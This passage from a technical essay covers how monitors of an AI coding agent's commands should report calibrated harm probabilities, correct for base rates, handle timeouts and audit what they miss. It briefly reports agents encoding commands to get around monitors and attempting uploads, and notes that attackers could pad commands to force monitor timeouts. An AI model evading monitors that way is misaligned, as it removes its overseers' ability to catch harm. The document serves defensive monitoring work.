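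The standard defines the underlying number as the sender's confidence that the data are correct, but leaves open how the sender arrives at it, so the number is not a calibrated probability either. While the scales were under discussion, one participant on the OASIS mailing list shared a diagram with some boundaries and values moved to align the scales better. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, bases its scores on the Admiralty scale's method of judging information, according to its *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment*. A shared conversion table makes tools consistent with each other, but making the numbers accurate requires labelled outcomes.

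It is safest to pass a monitor's numerical confidence through every program unchanged and convert it to a confidence level only for display to a person.

### The case for levels

Confidence levels make an interface no more stable than calibrated probabilities do. When a provider retrains its monitor, customers' code will keep running because it still receives "medium", but it will work properly only if the provider has refitted the boundaries so that "medium" covers the same probabilities as before. A provider that has done this already has calibrated probabilities, which would keep their meaning just as well.

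Levels can also hide changes. If the chance of harm in a group of commands rises from 0.2% to 0.9%, the average loss from allowing them more than quadruples. A customer who logs the numbers can notice this, but would miss it if the monitor reported only "low" both times. The list of levels can also change. The first version of the alerting protocol included "Very Likely", which OASIS now tells programs to treat as "Likely", and "critical" was added to the Codex reviewer's list.

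Numbers suggest more precision than the monitor has, which is a reasonable concern when people read them but not when code does. A probability of 0.3718 looks more exact than a few hundred labelled commands can justify. The US National Intelligence Council gave this reason for using words in 2007, explaining that numerical ratings would imply more rigour than it intended. Code that compares 0.3718 with 0.01 doesn't treat the extra digits as evidence of accuracy. Rounding the probability leaves the original error in place and usually introduces another.

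In one exception in the forecasting data, rounding forecasts below 15% to about 7% slightly improved the median Brier score across all forecasters, by 0.5%, and improved the median log loss by 7.5%. The reason is probably overconfidence, since someone who gives a 1% chance to events that happen 6% of the time scores better after rounding. An overconfident monitor could benefit in the same way, so a builder with no labelled cases has some reason to distrust the monitor's most extreme scores. A builder with labelled cases can correct the overconfidence directly with a calibration map. The builder can also set a minimum probability for the monitor, which leaves the rest of the scale unchanged.

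A short menu of levels also gives developers fewer ways to make mistakes. A developer who has to enter a number may choose 0.5 out of habit, which gave the worst result in the migration example even with perfectly calibrated probabilities. A menu prevents this if the provider has set sensible boundaries. But if "low" runs up to 10%, no option will produce a 1% threshold. Developers can also misread menus, as with Amazon's reversed filter strengths. It would be safer to ask developers how bad each kind of mistake is and let code calculate the threshold.

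The argument for confidence levels is much stronger when the monitor produces only a few distinct scores. If it only ever outputs 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, five levels carry the same information. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* makes the general point that a reversible change of labels leaves a message just as useful. Sending "95" may be worse in practice, because it looks like a probability and the level doesn't. But merging the five scores into three levels would lose information. An interface designed around five levels would also have to change if the builder later got finer scores, for instance by weighting the digits, while one that sends a calibrated probability could keep the same format.

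### Correcting how a model uses phrases

Language models may be better at choosing phrases than at writing numbers. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, asked models to answer questions and state their confidence, either as a probability or as a phrase from a list of 12. GPT-4o had written the list and defined each phrase. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 18 points with numbers and 7 with phrases. The gap was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions:

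| Model | Number, uncorrected | Phrase, uncorrected | Number after Platt scaling | Phrase replaced by a measured frequency | Phrase replaced by another phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 52 points | 22 points | 11 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42 points | 25 points | 3 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 points | 28 points | 12 points | 7 points | 7 points |

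Phrases may do better because a list of them shows the model the doubtful options, whereas models left to choose a number tend to repeat a few high ones. Correcting both outputs with labelled cases mostly removes the advantage. These models are from 2024 and the questions had nothing to do with safety, so phrases are worth trying in a monitor's prompt, but they may not outperform numbers there.

Wang and colleagues treat each phrase as a spread of probabilities instead of a single value. "Maybe", for example, could be a curve that peaks at 50% and falls on both sides. To measure calibration, they divide the scale from 0 to 100% into 100 narrow groups. Each case counts towards every group, weighted by how much of the phrase's curve falls in that group. This method allows for the fact that people use a phrase to mean a range and disagree about where that range lies.

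Their correction changes which phrase the speaker uses without changing what the phrases mean. For every pair of phrases, they calculate how much the calibration error would change if one replaced the other. *Optimal transport*, an optimisation method, then finds the set of replacements that reduces the error most, with a penalty for departing too far from the original mix of phrases. The result may be an instruction such as "change 30% of your uses of 'likely' to 'maybe'".

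The method makes most sense for people. Wang and colleagues applied it to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital, using the more detailed CT scan to judge what the radiologist wrote about the X-ray. The radiologists were generally overconfident when they used strong phrases and underconfident when they used weak ones. For edema, a build-up of fluid, the method recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". A radiologist can follow that advice more easily than a formula, although nobody has yet tested whether radiologists would follow it.

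Replacing one phrase with another is unnecessary when the receiver is a program. The new phrase depends only on the old one, so it adds no information, and by Blackwell's theorem an ideal program does at least as well with the original. If the correction turns both "present" and "likely" into "may", the distinction between them is lost. It is better to keep the model's phrase and look up how often commands with that phrase turned out to be harmful. Wang and colleagues tested this as a comparison, and in the table it did as well as replacing phrases for two models and better for GPT-4o.

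A monitor could therefore choose from a fixed list of phrases, and a small piece of code could convert the chosen phrase to its measured frequency before passing it to the receiving program. The builder would have to label enough commands to measure the frequency for every phrase on the list, with at least 299 for any phrase that the program will treat as a probability below 1%.

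## Correcting for a changed base rate

A frequency measured on labelled commands stays accurate only while harmful commands are as common as they were in the labelled set. In the running example, harmful commands make up 10% of the builder's test set but 0.1% of live traffic. If the monitor's probabilities fit the test set perfectly, they will therefore be far too high on live traffic.

### Precision when harm is rare

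Suppose the monitor misses 10% of harmful commands and flags 1% of harmless ones, both in the test set and in live traffic. For every 10,000 commands, that gives:

| | Test set, 10% harmful | Live traffic, 0.1% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful commands flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless commands flagged | 90 of 9,000 | about 100 of 9,990 |
| Precision | 91% | 8% |

The monitor is exactly as good at telling the two kinds of command apart as it was before. Its precision drops because live traffic contains a hundred times fewer harmful commands to flag. With a base rate π, a miss rate *m* and a false alarm rate *f*,

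precision = π(1 − *m*) / (π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*)

The best action for a flagged command changes too. In the test set, blocking the 990 flagged commands loses 450 units on the 90 harmless ones, while sending them all to the second check loses 990. In live traffic, blocking the 109 flagged commands loses 500 units and checking them loses 109. A builder who tuned the program on the test set would choose blocking and lose about 390 more units than necessary per 10,000 live commands.

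Security researchers met this problem long before guard models existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, its precision would fall only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. The same is true in the running example, where catching all ten harmful commands would give the monitor a precision of 9%, while halving its false alarm rate would give it 15%.

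Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms that were usually false. A program receiving such alarms would instead keep blocking harmless commands.

Published evaluations often don't show how far a detector's precision falls when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. A detector they trained themselves had an AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. With 0.1% of sessions under attack, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.4%.

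A balanced test can reward a monitor for flagging everything. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict from an agent's early steps whether it will act unethically, using equal numbers of ethical and unethical records. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small general-purpose model, had an F1 score of 0.667 in all five subject areas, which is the score a model would get by calling every record unethical. The three Qwen3Guard models scored 0.18 to 0.26. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.002.

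Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, used a more realistic mix. They collected the responses of seven open-weight models to the same prompts and had a language model judge whether each response complied with a malicious request. In the test set, 3.56% of the responses did. The middle column below gives the precision they measured when classifiers read both prompt and response. The other columns apply the same error rates to other base rates:

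| Classifier | If 50% were harmful | Measured, 3.56% harmful | If 0.1% were harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa-v3 detector, off the shelf | 71% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, off the shelf | 85% | 17% | 0.6% |
| WildGuard, off the shelf | 96% | 50% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on this task | 99% | 75% | 7.5% |

The off-the-shelf models had learned other definitions of harm, so part of their poor precision comes from the change of task. The fine-tuned Llama Guard missed 12% of the harmful responses and had a false alarm rate of about 1.1%. The invented monitor in the running example is about that good, and a builder shouldn't count on having a better one. In *CorrectGuard*, three guard models had average false alarm rates of 6% to 10% and miss rates of 46% to 59% over thirteen datasets. At those rates and a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be right.

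### The correction in odds

If the builder knows both base rates, the correction takes one line of arithmetic. It is easiest in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. For example, probabilities of 90% and 10% are odds of 9 and 1/9.

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a score is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Bayes' theorem connects it to the other two quantities:

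odds of harm given the score = likelihood ratio × odds of harm before seeing the score

Suppose the monitor's probabilities were fitted on the test set, and it gives a command a 90% probability of harm. In the test set, the odds of harm were 1/9 before the score and 9 after it, so the likelihood ratio is 9 ÷ (1/9) = 81. In live traffic, the odds before the score are 0.001/0.999 = 1/999. The corrected odds are therefore 81/999 = 0.081, which is a probability of 0.081/1.081 = 7.5%.

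The running example's thresholds are 1% and 80%, so the program would have blocked this command at 90%, but at 7.5% it should send it to the second check. A program with no second check should still block it, because 7.5% is above its threshold of 4.8%.

The builder doesn't have to work out the likelihood ratio each time. Moving from a 10% to a 0.1% base rate divides every command's odds by 111:

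| Probability fitted on the test set | Corrected for live traffic | Action before | Action after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1% | Check | Allow |
| 50% | 0.9% | Check | Allow |
| 90% | 7.5% | Block | Check |
| 99% | 47% | Block | Check |
| 99.9% | 90% | Block | Block |

For a monitor calibrated with Platt scaling, the same correction subtracts ln 111, or about 4.7, from the shift *b*. The order of the commands doesn't change. A threshold chosen to cap the false alarm rate needs no correction, because it depends only on the scores of harmless commands.

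The builder could also leave the scores alone and move the thresholds, so that the program allows commands with a test-set probability below 53% and blocks those above 99.8%. The higher threshold is almost impossible to verify. To be 95% sure that so few of the commands above it are harmless, the builder would need about 1,330 of them in the test set, all harmful, but a test set of 10,000 commands contains only 1,000 harmful ones. Until more labels come in, it is safer for the program to send those commands to the check.

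### What happens to "high"

Suppose the monitor sends a level instead, and the provider has defined "high" as a probability above 80%, fitted on the test set. The correction turns 80% into 3.5%, so in live traffic "high" covers probabilities from 3.5% to nearly 100%. A command that scored 85% has a 4.9% chance of being harmful and needs a check, while one that scored 99.9% has a 90% chance and needs blocking. A program that receives only "high" can't tell these commands apart, but it could correct the probabilities if the monitor sent them.

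The program can still correct the overall probability for a label if it knows how often harmful and harmless commands get that label. If the monitor labels 90% of harmful commands and 1% of harmless ones "high", the label has a likelihood ratio of 90. When 1 in 1,000 live commands is harmful, the program can calculate that about 8% of those labelled "high" are harmful. A published range such as "above 80%" isn't enough for this calculation.

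The provider could instead refit the boundaries so that "high" again means above 80% in live traffic. Only commands with a test-set probability above 99.8% would keep the "high" label. If a customer's program checks "high" commands and allows the rest, it would then allow nearly all commands, even though its code hadn't changed. Customers also have different base rates, so boundaries refitted for one would be wrong for another.

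### Sending the evidence and leaving out the base rate

The monitor could avoid the problem by sending the likelihood ratio itself. Each receiving program would multiply it by the odds of harm in its own traffic. With the running example's costs, a ratio of 81 leads to different actions in different places:

| Where the program runs | Base rate | Probability of harm | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
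| The coding agent's live traffic | 0.1% | 7.5% | Check |
| An agent that reads email from strangers | 2% | 62% | Check |
| A security exercise with many planted attacks | 50% | 99% | Block |

The program can also convert its thresholds to likelihood ratios once and compare the ratio for each message with them. At a base rate of 0.1%, it should check commands with a ratio above about 10 and block those with a ratio above about 4,000.

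Speaker recognition, in which software checks whether a particular person is speaking in a recording, adopted this kind of message years ago. A bank that verifies callers expects most of them to be genuine, while an investigator searching thousands of calls for one voice expects hardly any matches. A yes-or-no answer tuned for the bank would give the investigator mostly false matches.

*Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection* (Brümmer and du Preez, 2006) proposed a way to evaluate detectors that output the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and leave the decision to the user. The measure can be read as an expected loss over a range of applications, so a detector can't score well by suiting only one of them. The paper also showed how to split the result into how well the detector separates speakers and how well calibrated its ratios are.

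NIST, the US standards institute, regularly evaluates such systems and used to ask for a decision and a confidence score. In its 2012 evaluation, it required the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio as the score and dropped the decision, because anyone with a well-founded ratio can work out the threshold. A ratio of 81 would be sent as 4.4.

A monitor's likelihood ratio must be calibrated, just as a probability must. To get a calibrated ratio, a builder can fit a probability on labelled cases, convert it to odds, and divide by the base odds of those cases. If an uncalibrated monitor reports a ratio of 81 when the true ratio is 8, using the right base rate won't correct the error.

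Like a reader who adjusts a probability word for the base rate, a program can count evidence twice. If the monitor has learned to give database migrations higher ratios because they are harmful more often, a program that also uses a base rate specific to migrations counts the type of command twice. The program should use a single base rate for all commands unless the builder has fitted the ratios separately within each type.

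Likelihood ratios are also unfamiliar to most developers, and someone could easily mistake 81 for a percentage. A probability sent with the base rate it was fitted at contains the same information, since the developer can calculate the 81 from 90% and 10%. A developer who ignores the base rate still gets a number with a familiar meaning, although it may be badly out of date.

### Estimating the base rate without labels

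All of these corrections require the live base rate, which few builders know. For some kinds of harm, even extensive monitoring finds no cases. OpenAI has reported that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. It found agents encoding commands to get around monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no real case of sabotage. A count of zero gives only an upper limit on the base rate, and that limit is loose if the monitor might have missed some cases.

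Labelling random commands is the most direct way to estimate a base rate, but it takes a great many labels when harm is this rare. Some statistical methods need no new labels. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic whose software normally predicts pneumonia in 0.1% of patients and then, one week in January, in 5%. The software hasn't changed, so the jump suggests that pneumonia has become more common, even before anyone confirms a diagnosis.

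Their method works backwards from the share of cases that the classifier flags. A monitor flags harmful commands at the rate 1 − *m* and harmless ones at the rate *f*, so its overall flag rate is

*r* = π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

In the running example, the monitor flags 1.089% of live commands. The estimated base rate is (1.089% − 1%)/0.89 = 0.1%, which is correct. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of cases grows, for any number of classes. This holds even if the monitor is biased and uncalibrated, as long as it flags harmful and harmless commands at different rates and the labelled set includes both.

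Nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a small error in the measured false alarm rate causes a large error in the estimated base rate. Suppose the builder measured a false alarm rate of 1% in the test set, but the true rate in live traffic is 0.9%. The monitor then flags 0.989% of commands, and the estimated base rate is (0.989% − 1%)/0.89 = −0.012%. If the true false alarm rate is 1.1%, the estimate is 0.21%, about twice the real base rate.

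Errors of this size are hard to avoid. If the builder measured the 1% on 9,000 harmless test commands, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, and the estimated base rate could be anywhere from below zero to about 0.3%. Estimating the base rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take nearly 200,000 labelled harmless commands. A builder who had labelled that many live commands would already have found about 200 harmful ones and would not need the method.

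A negative base rate estimate is an obvious sign of trouble. Code that silently replaces it with zero is worse, because every corrected probability then becomes zero and the program allows every command. The builder should use a minimum base rate above zero in the correction.

Using a stricter threshold for the estimate makes it less sensitive to errors in the false alarm rate. Suppose that at this threshold the monitor catches only half of the harmful commands but flags 0.01% of the harmless ones. If the true false alarm rate is again a tenth lower than the builder thinks, the estimate falls only from 0.1% to 0.098%.

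*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a method that estimates the new base rate from all the scores, not just the share above a threshold. The first estimate is the average of the live scores. The method then corrects the original scores for the difference between this estimate and the labelled set's base rate, and averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate. It repeats these two steps, correcting the original scores each time, until the estimate stops changing.

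Suppose the running example's monitor gives only two probabilities, 90.9% for flagged commands and 1.1% for the rest. On 10,000 live commands, the estimated base rate starts at 10% and falls to 2.1%, 0.93%, 0.59%, 0.44% and 0.35% over the first five rounds. It approaches 0.1% but takes more than thirty rounds to reach 0.11%. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in an experiment with much higher base rates, but five would be far too few here.

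In that experiment, they trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on sets of 1,000 cases with different mixes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the iterative method estimated 14.7% on average and the method based on flag rates estimated 18.1%. Both estimates erred toward the training set's 50%. Even so, a rough estimate gave most of the benefit of knowing the true base rate. The network classified 90.1% of cases correctly without a correction, 93.6% with the iterative estimate and 94.0% with the true base rate.

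Those errors, of 4.7 and 8.1 percentage points, are dozens of times as large as the base rate in the running example. Unlike the flag-rate method, the iterative method also depends on the original probabilities being reasonably well calibrated. The iterative method never gives a negative number, but that can hide the problem. If the true false alarm rate is 0.9% rather than 1%, the estimates in the two-score example shrink towards zero, and the program ends up allowing everything.

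Labeling a small number of flagged commands works better. In the running example, the monitor flags 109 of every 10,000 commands, and reviewers who labeled those 109 would find about 9 harmful ones. This measures the precision directly, without assuming a false alarm rate. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 4% to 15%, but it lies entirely between 1% and 80%, so the builder knows that an average flag should lead to a check. Dividing the 9 harmful commands by the monitor's 90% detection rate also gives an estimate of 10 harmful commands in 10,000, or a base rate of 0.1%.

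### When harmful or harmless cases change

The correction and both label-free estimates assume that only the proportions of harmful and harmless commands have changed, and that each class still gets the same distribution of scores. Saerens and colleagues consider this assumption natural when someone has chosen the labelled cases only by their class. The running example's test set meets that condition if the builder drew harmful and harmless commands at random from live traffic and included more of the harmful ones. The assumption may not hold if a test team wrote the harmful commands, because those may score differently from the harmful commands in live traffic.

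Changes over time are less predictable. Lipton and colleagues distinguish a change in how common each class is from a change in which inputs appear, where a given input keeps the same chance of belonging to each class. They link the first kind to cases where the class causes the input. For example, a disease causes symptoms, so an epidemic makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms. Similarly, an attacker causes an agent to run suspicious commands, so a wave of attacks may not change what a typical attack looks like.

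In accidents, by contrast, the command itself often causes the harm. Suppose migrations are harmful 2% of the time, other commands are harmful 0.05% of the time, and the monitor reports exactly those probabilities. If migrations grow from a tenth of all commands to half, the base rate rises from about 0.25% to 1%. Each migration still has a 2% chance of being harmful, so the monitor's probabilities remain correct. A program that adjusted them for the new base rate would wrongly raise the 2% to about 8%.

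The mix of harmless cases can also change while the base rate stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues varied how many of the harmless sessions in their test were easily mistaken for attacks. With attacks fixed at 2%, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, so the detector's false alarm rate must have varied by a factor of more than three. In the running example, changing that rate by one-tenth was enough to make the estimated base rate negative.

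A detector can lose its ability to distinguish attacks from harmless runs when it is used in a new environment. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent records, and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. None ranked attacks above harmless runs better than chance (AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52), although one of the designs reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. If the running example's monitor failed in the same way, a score with a likelihood ratio of 81 in the test set could have a ratio near 1 in live traffic. The base-rate correction would then turn 90% into 7.5%, when the correct probability was about 0.1%.

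New kinds of harm mainly raise the miss rate. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), every guard model did at least 6.5 percentage points worse on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 from public benchmarks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail run by the security company Sangfor that let through requests for help with gambling operations, a topic missing from its training. The requests used ordinary wording, so filters for strange or adversarial phrasing didn't catch them either.

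Harm that the monitor doesn't recognise also distorts the estimated base rate. Suppose a new kind of harm appears in 0.1% of the running example's live commands, in addition to the existing 0.1%, and the monitor flags only a tenth of those commands. The flag rate rises from 1.089% to 1.098%. The estimated base rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, although the true rate has doubled to 0.2%.

Sandoval and Topcu point out that a classifier's block rate can't reveal this kind of harm, because the classifier lets it through. They simulated ten new campaigns by adding categories of harm to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. Between 10.5% and 40.9% of the added material was unsafe and got past the classifier. Their probes for wrong verdicts detected all ten campaigns, though they had not been trained on these categories. But by the time of the typical first alarm, the new category already made up 11.5%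 of the traffic, more than a hundred times the base rate in the running example.

Labelling the flagged commands wouldn't reveal most of the new harm either. Reviewers would have to look at commands the monitor had passed, and in this example they would need a random sample of about 3,300 for a 95% chance of seeing even one case of the new kind.

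## Specifying the message and keeping it valid

A probability of 7.5% is useful to a receiving program only if the program also has information on the event it refers to, the assumed base rate, and whether the builder has tested the monitor that produced it. The sample message below includes this information with the number. The message is a synthesis rather than an existing standard, and it takes the separate probability and severity from Google Cloud, an explicit value for "unknown" from the Common Alerting Protocol, and the treatment of base rates from speaker recognition.

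In the running example, the coding agent proposes to delete some old branches on a shared server. The monitor's probability is 90% on the test set but 7.5% in live traffic.

| Field | Sample value | What the program does if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Assessed | Second check |
| Event | Destroys data the user wanted to keep | Second check |
| Probability | 0.075 | Second check |
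| Base rate assumed | 0.001 | Second check |
| Severity | Shared branch, no backup found | Assumes the highest loss for this type of command |
| 95% interval | 0.05 to 0.11 | Carries on |
| Labels behind the estimate | 200 | Carries on |
| Versions | Monitor 4.2, policy 7, calibration 12 | Second check |

The event field names one kind of harm, because a single probability of "unsafe" can hide the kind that matters most. For example, suppose a command has a 2% chance of destroying wanted data, which would lose 100 units, and a separate 0.1% chance of leaking a credential, which would lose 5,000. Allowing the command loses 2 + 5 = 7 units on average, while blocking it loses about 4.9. A program that received only "2.1% unsafe" and assumed the usual loss of 100 units would estimate the average loss from allowing it at 2.1, so without a second check it would allow the command. A monitor that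 covers several harms should send a probability for each.

The program needs either a probability with its base rate or a likelihood ratio. Sending both adds nothing, and the two could be inconsistent. The base rate field must hold the rate used to calculate the probability. If the monitor sent the corrected 7.5% with the test set's base rate of 10%, a program that adjusts for base rates would correct the probability a second time, get 0.07%, and allow the command.

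The monitor uses the severity field to describe what the command would damage, since it may be the only component that searched for a backup. The receiving program keeps the list that assigns a loss to each kind of damage, because the customer knows how bad it is to lose a branch. In this example, the list assigns 100 units to losing the branch, so allowing the command loses 7.5 units on average and checking it loses 1.

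The monitor, the policy and the calibration map can change independently, so each has its own version number. The program keeps a list of the combinations the builder has tested and sends any command with a combination not on the list to the second check.

The interval comes from 200 labelled test commands with scores close to this one, of which 180 (90%) were harmful. The 95% interval for that share is about 85% to 93%, which becomes 5% to 11% after the base-rate correction. It accounts only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of labels. If the live base rate were 0.2%, the probability would be 14%, which is above the interval.

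### Likelihood and confidence in the analysis

US intelligence analysts must not state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment in the same sentence. ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies, set this rule in *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, which distinguishes the two. An analyst's confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's grasp of the topic. The National Intelligence University reports that sentences combining likelihood and confidence had confused senior readers.

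Developers could easily make the same mistake and discount a warning that reads "Probability 0.075, confidence low", even though weak evidence means the true probability could be higher as well as lower. The word "confidence" is also ambiguous, because Amazon's content filter uses it for the likelihood of harm. An interval and a count of labels are harder to misread.

For a single command, a program that minimises its average loss can ignore the interval. Suppose a group of commands has either a 0.2% or a 1.6% chance of harm, and the builder considers both equally plausible. Allowing one of these commands loses 0.9 units on average, the same as if the builder knew the chance was 0.9%. A second check loses 1 unit, so the program should allow the command.

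The uncertainty matters when many such commands arrive. Allowing 10,000 of them loses 9,000 units on average. If the builder knew the true figure, the program would allow them all if it were 0.2%, losing 2,000 units, and check them all if it were 1.6%, losing 10,000. That averages 6,000, so knowing the figure saves an average of 3,000 units for every 10,000 commands. Labeling about 500 commands would usually show which figure is right, because reviewers would expect to find 1 harmful command at 0.2% and 8 at 1.6%.

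The interval is therefore most useful for deciding what to label next. A program that must keep the chance of harm below a fixed limit can also compare the interval's upper end with that limit.

### When there is no probability to send

Three commands might reach the program without a warning for different reasons. The monitor gave the first a 0.05% chance of harm and timed out on the second. It also gave the third a 0.05% chance, but that command is in a database language missing from the calibration set, so nobody knows how often such commands are harmful at that score. A program that records all three as zero will allow all three, and nobody reading the log later can tell the three cases apart.

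Something similar happened at Anthropic on a large scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A flag meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so nothing from those chats reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had a model screen all the chats, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 62.

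A status field alone would not have exposed that gap, because a monitor that doesn't run doesn't send a status. The receiving program has to write "not assessed" itself whenever a command goes ahead without a message, and somebody has to compare the number of commands with the number of messages. Customers who use OpenAI's misalignment alerts need a similar comparison. OpenAI doesn't monitor requests made through its Chat Completions interface, so an absence of alerts there is not evidence that the agents behaved well.

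"Unfamiliar input" means the monitor ran but the calibration map doesn't cover the case. A crude rule is enough to start with, such as using this status when there are fewer than 100 labelled commands for that tool or language. The monitor should leave the probability empty and log the raw score. Sending these commands to the second check is a sensible default, since it has a lower expected loss than allowing them if more than 1% are harmful.

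The right response to a timeout depends on its cause. If timeouts occur at random, a timed-out command has the usual 0.1% chance of being harmful, and allowing it loses 0.1 units on average. But an attacker may be able to cause a timeout by padding a command with thousands of lines of text. If that raised the harmful share of timed-out commands to 2%, allowing one would lose 2 units on average. Until reviewers have labelled enough timed-out commands to estimate that share, the program should retry once and then use the second check. The log also has to record timeouts separately from denials, as OpenAI does in Codex.

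A long outage needs a different rule, because checking 10,000 commands would lose 10,000 units, while allowing them all would lose about 1,000. If each command has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, a check is worthwhile only for commands whose harm could exceed 1,000 units, such as production migrations. If the second check is down too, the program should hold those commands and call a person, as Claude Code's auto mode does after repeated refusals.

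Malformed messages are most dangerous when the code accepts them. In JavaScript, an empty value (null) counts as 0 when compared with a number, so a program that allows commands with a probability below 0.01 will allow one whose probability is null. In most languages, the marker for an invalid number (NaN) is neither above nor below any threshold, so a program that blocks commands above 0.8, checks those from 0.01 up and allows everything else will allow a command whose probability is NaN.

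It is safer for the program to choose "allow" only after confirming that the status is "assessed", the versions are on its list, and the probability is a number between 0 and 1 and below the threshold. If a message fails validation, the program should trigger the second check rather than try to repair the message, for example by guessing that "7.5" means 7.5%.

### After a change

Findings about how well a company monitors its internal agents can become outdated quickly because the set-up keeps changing, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Builders can slow this down by pinning the version of the monitor where the provider allows it, and upgrading only after a test. How much work an upgrade takes depends on what has changed:

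| What changed | Are the old labels still right? | What the builder redoes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor's model or prompt | Yes | Rescores the labelled commands and refits the map |
| The policy | Not where the definition of harm moved | Relabels the affected commands, then refits |
| The base rate alone | Yes | Replaces the base rate |
| The kinds of command the agent runs | Yes, but they may not cover the new kinds | Labels new commands, then refits |

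A provider may also change a monitor without announcing it. To catch this, the builder can replay a fixed set of a few hundred commands every day and before each upgrade. The inputs never change, so a shift in the scores must come from the monitor or the code around it. Language model scores often vary slightly between runs, so the builder should first replay the set several times to learn the normal range. The set should include commands close to each threshold, where a small shift changes the action.

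### Finding what the monitor missed

Fixed test cases can't show what the monitor misses in new traffic, and neither can its flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of them. Reading all the flagged transcripts still wouldn't show which others the monitors should have flagged. Testing the monitor on cases that employees noticed helps little, because employees may catch only the obvious ones, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out.

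The builder therefore has to label a random sample of *unflagged* commands. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate how many labels this takes. For a harmful share *p*, an accepted relative error *r* and 95% confidence,

labels needed = 3.84 × (1 − *p*) / (*r*² × *p*)

| Harmful share of the unflagged cases | Labels to estimate it within 20% | Labels to estimate it within 10% |
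| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |
| 0.01% | about 960,000 | about 3.8 million |

The last row applies the formula to the running example, where the monitor misses about 1 harmful command for every 10,000 commands it checks. Few builders can label that many, so most will settle for an upper limit. If a builder labels 3,000 random unflagged commands and finds none harmful, they can be 95% sure that fewer than 0.1% of all unflagged commands are harmful. That still allows almost 10 misses for every 9 harmful commands the monitor catches, so the miss rate could be as high as 52%.

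Labels go further if the builder takes more of them at higher scores. Over a million commands, the running example's monitor leaves 989,100 unflagged, and 100 of those are harmful. Suppose 80 of the 100 are among the 10,000 unflagged commands with the highest scores. The builder has 10,000 labels to spend:

| | All chosen at random | 2,000 from the top 10,000, the other 8,000 from the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
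| Harmful commands the reviewers can expect to find | 1 | 16 |
| Standard error of the estimated total | 99 | 53 |
| Random labels needed for the same accuracy | 10,000 | about 35,000 |

To estimate the total, the builder multiplies the harmful share found in each band by the number of commands in that band and adds the results, so the extra labels at the top don't bias the estimate. But a typical audit would find 16 harmful commands at the top and none lower down. Even if none of the 8,000 commands labeled lower down are harmful, up to about 370 of the other 979,100 commands could be. Misses that the monitor scored very low are therefore hard to rule out, so most of the labels should still go to commands with very low scores.

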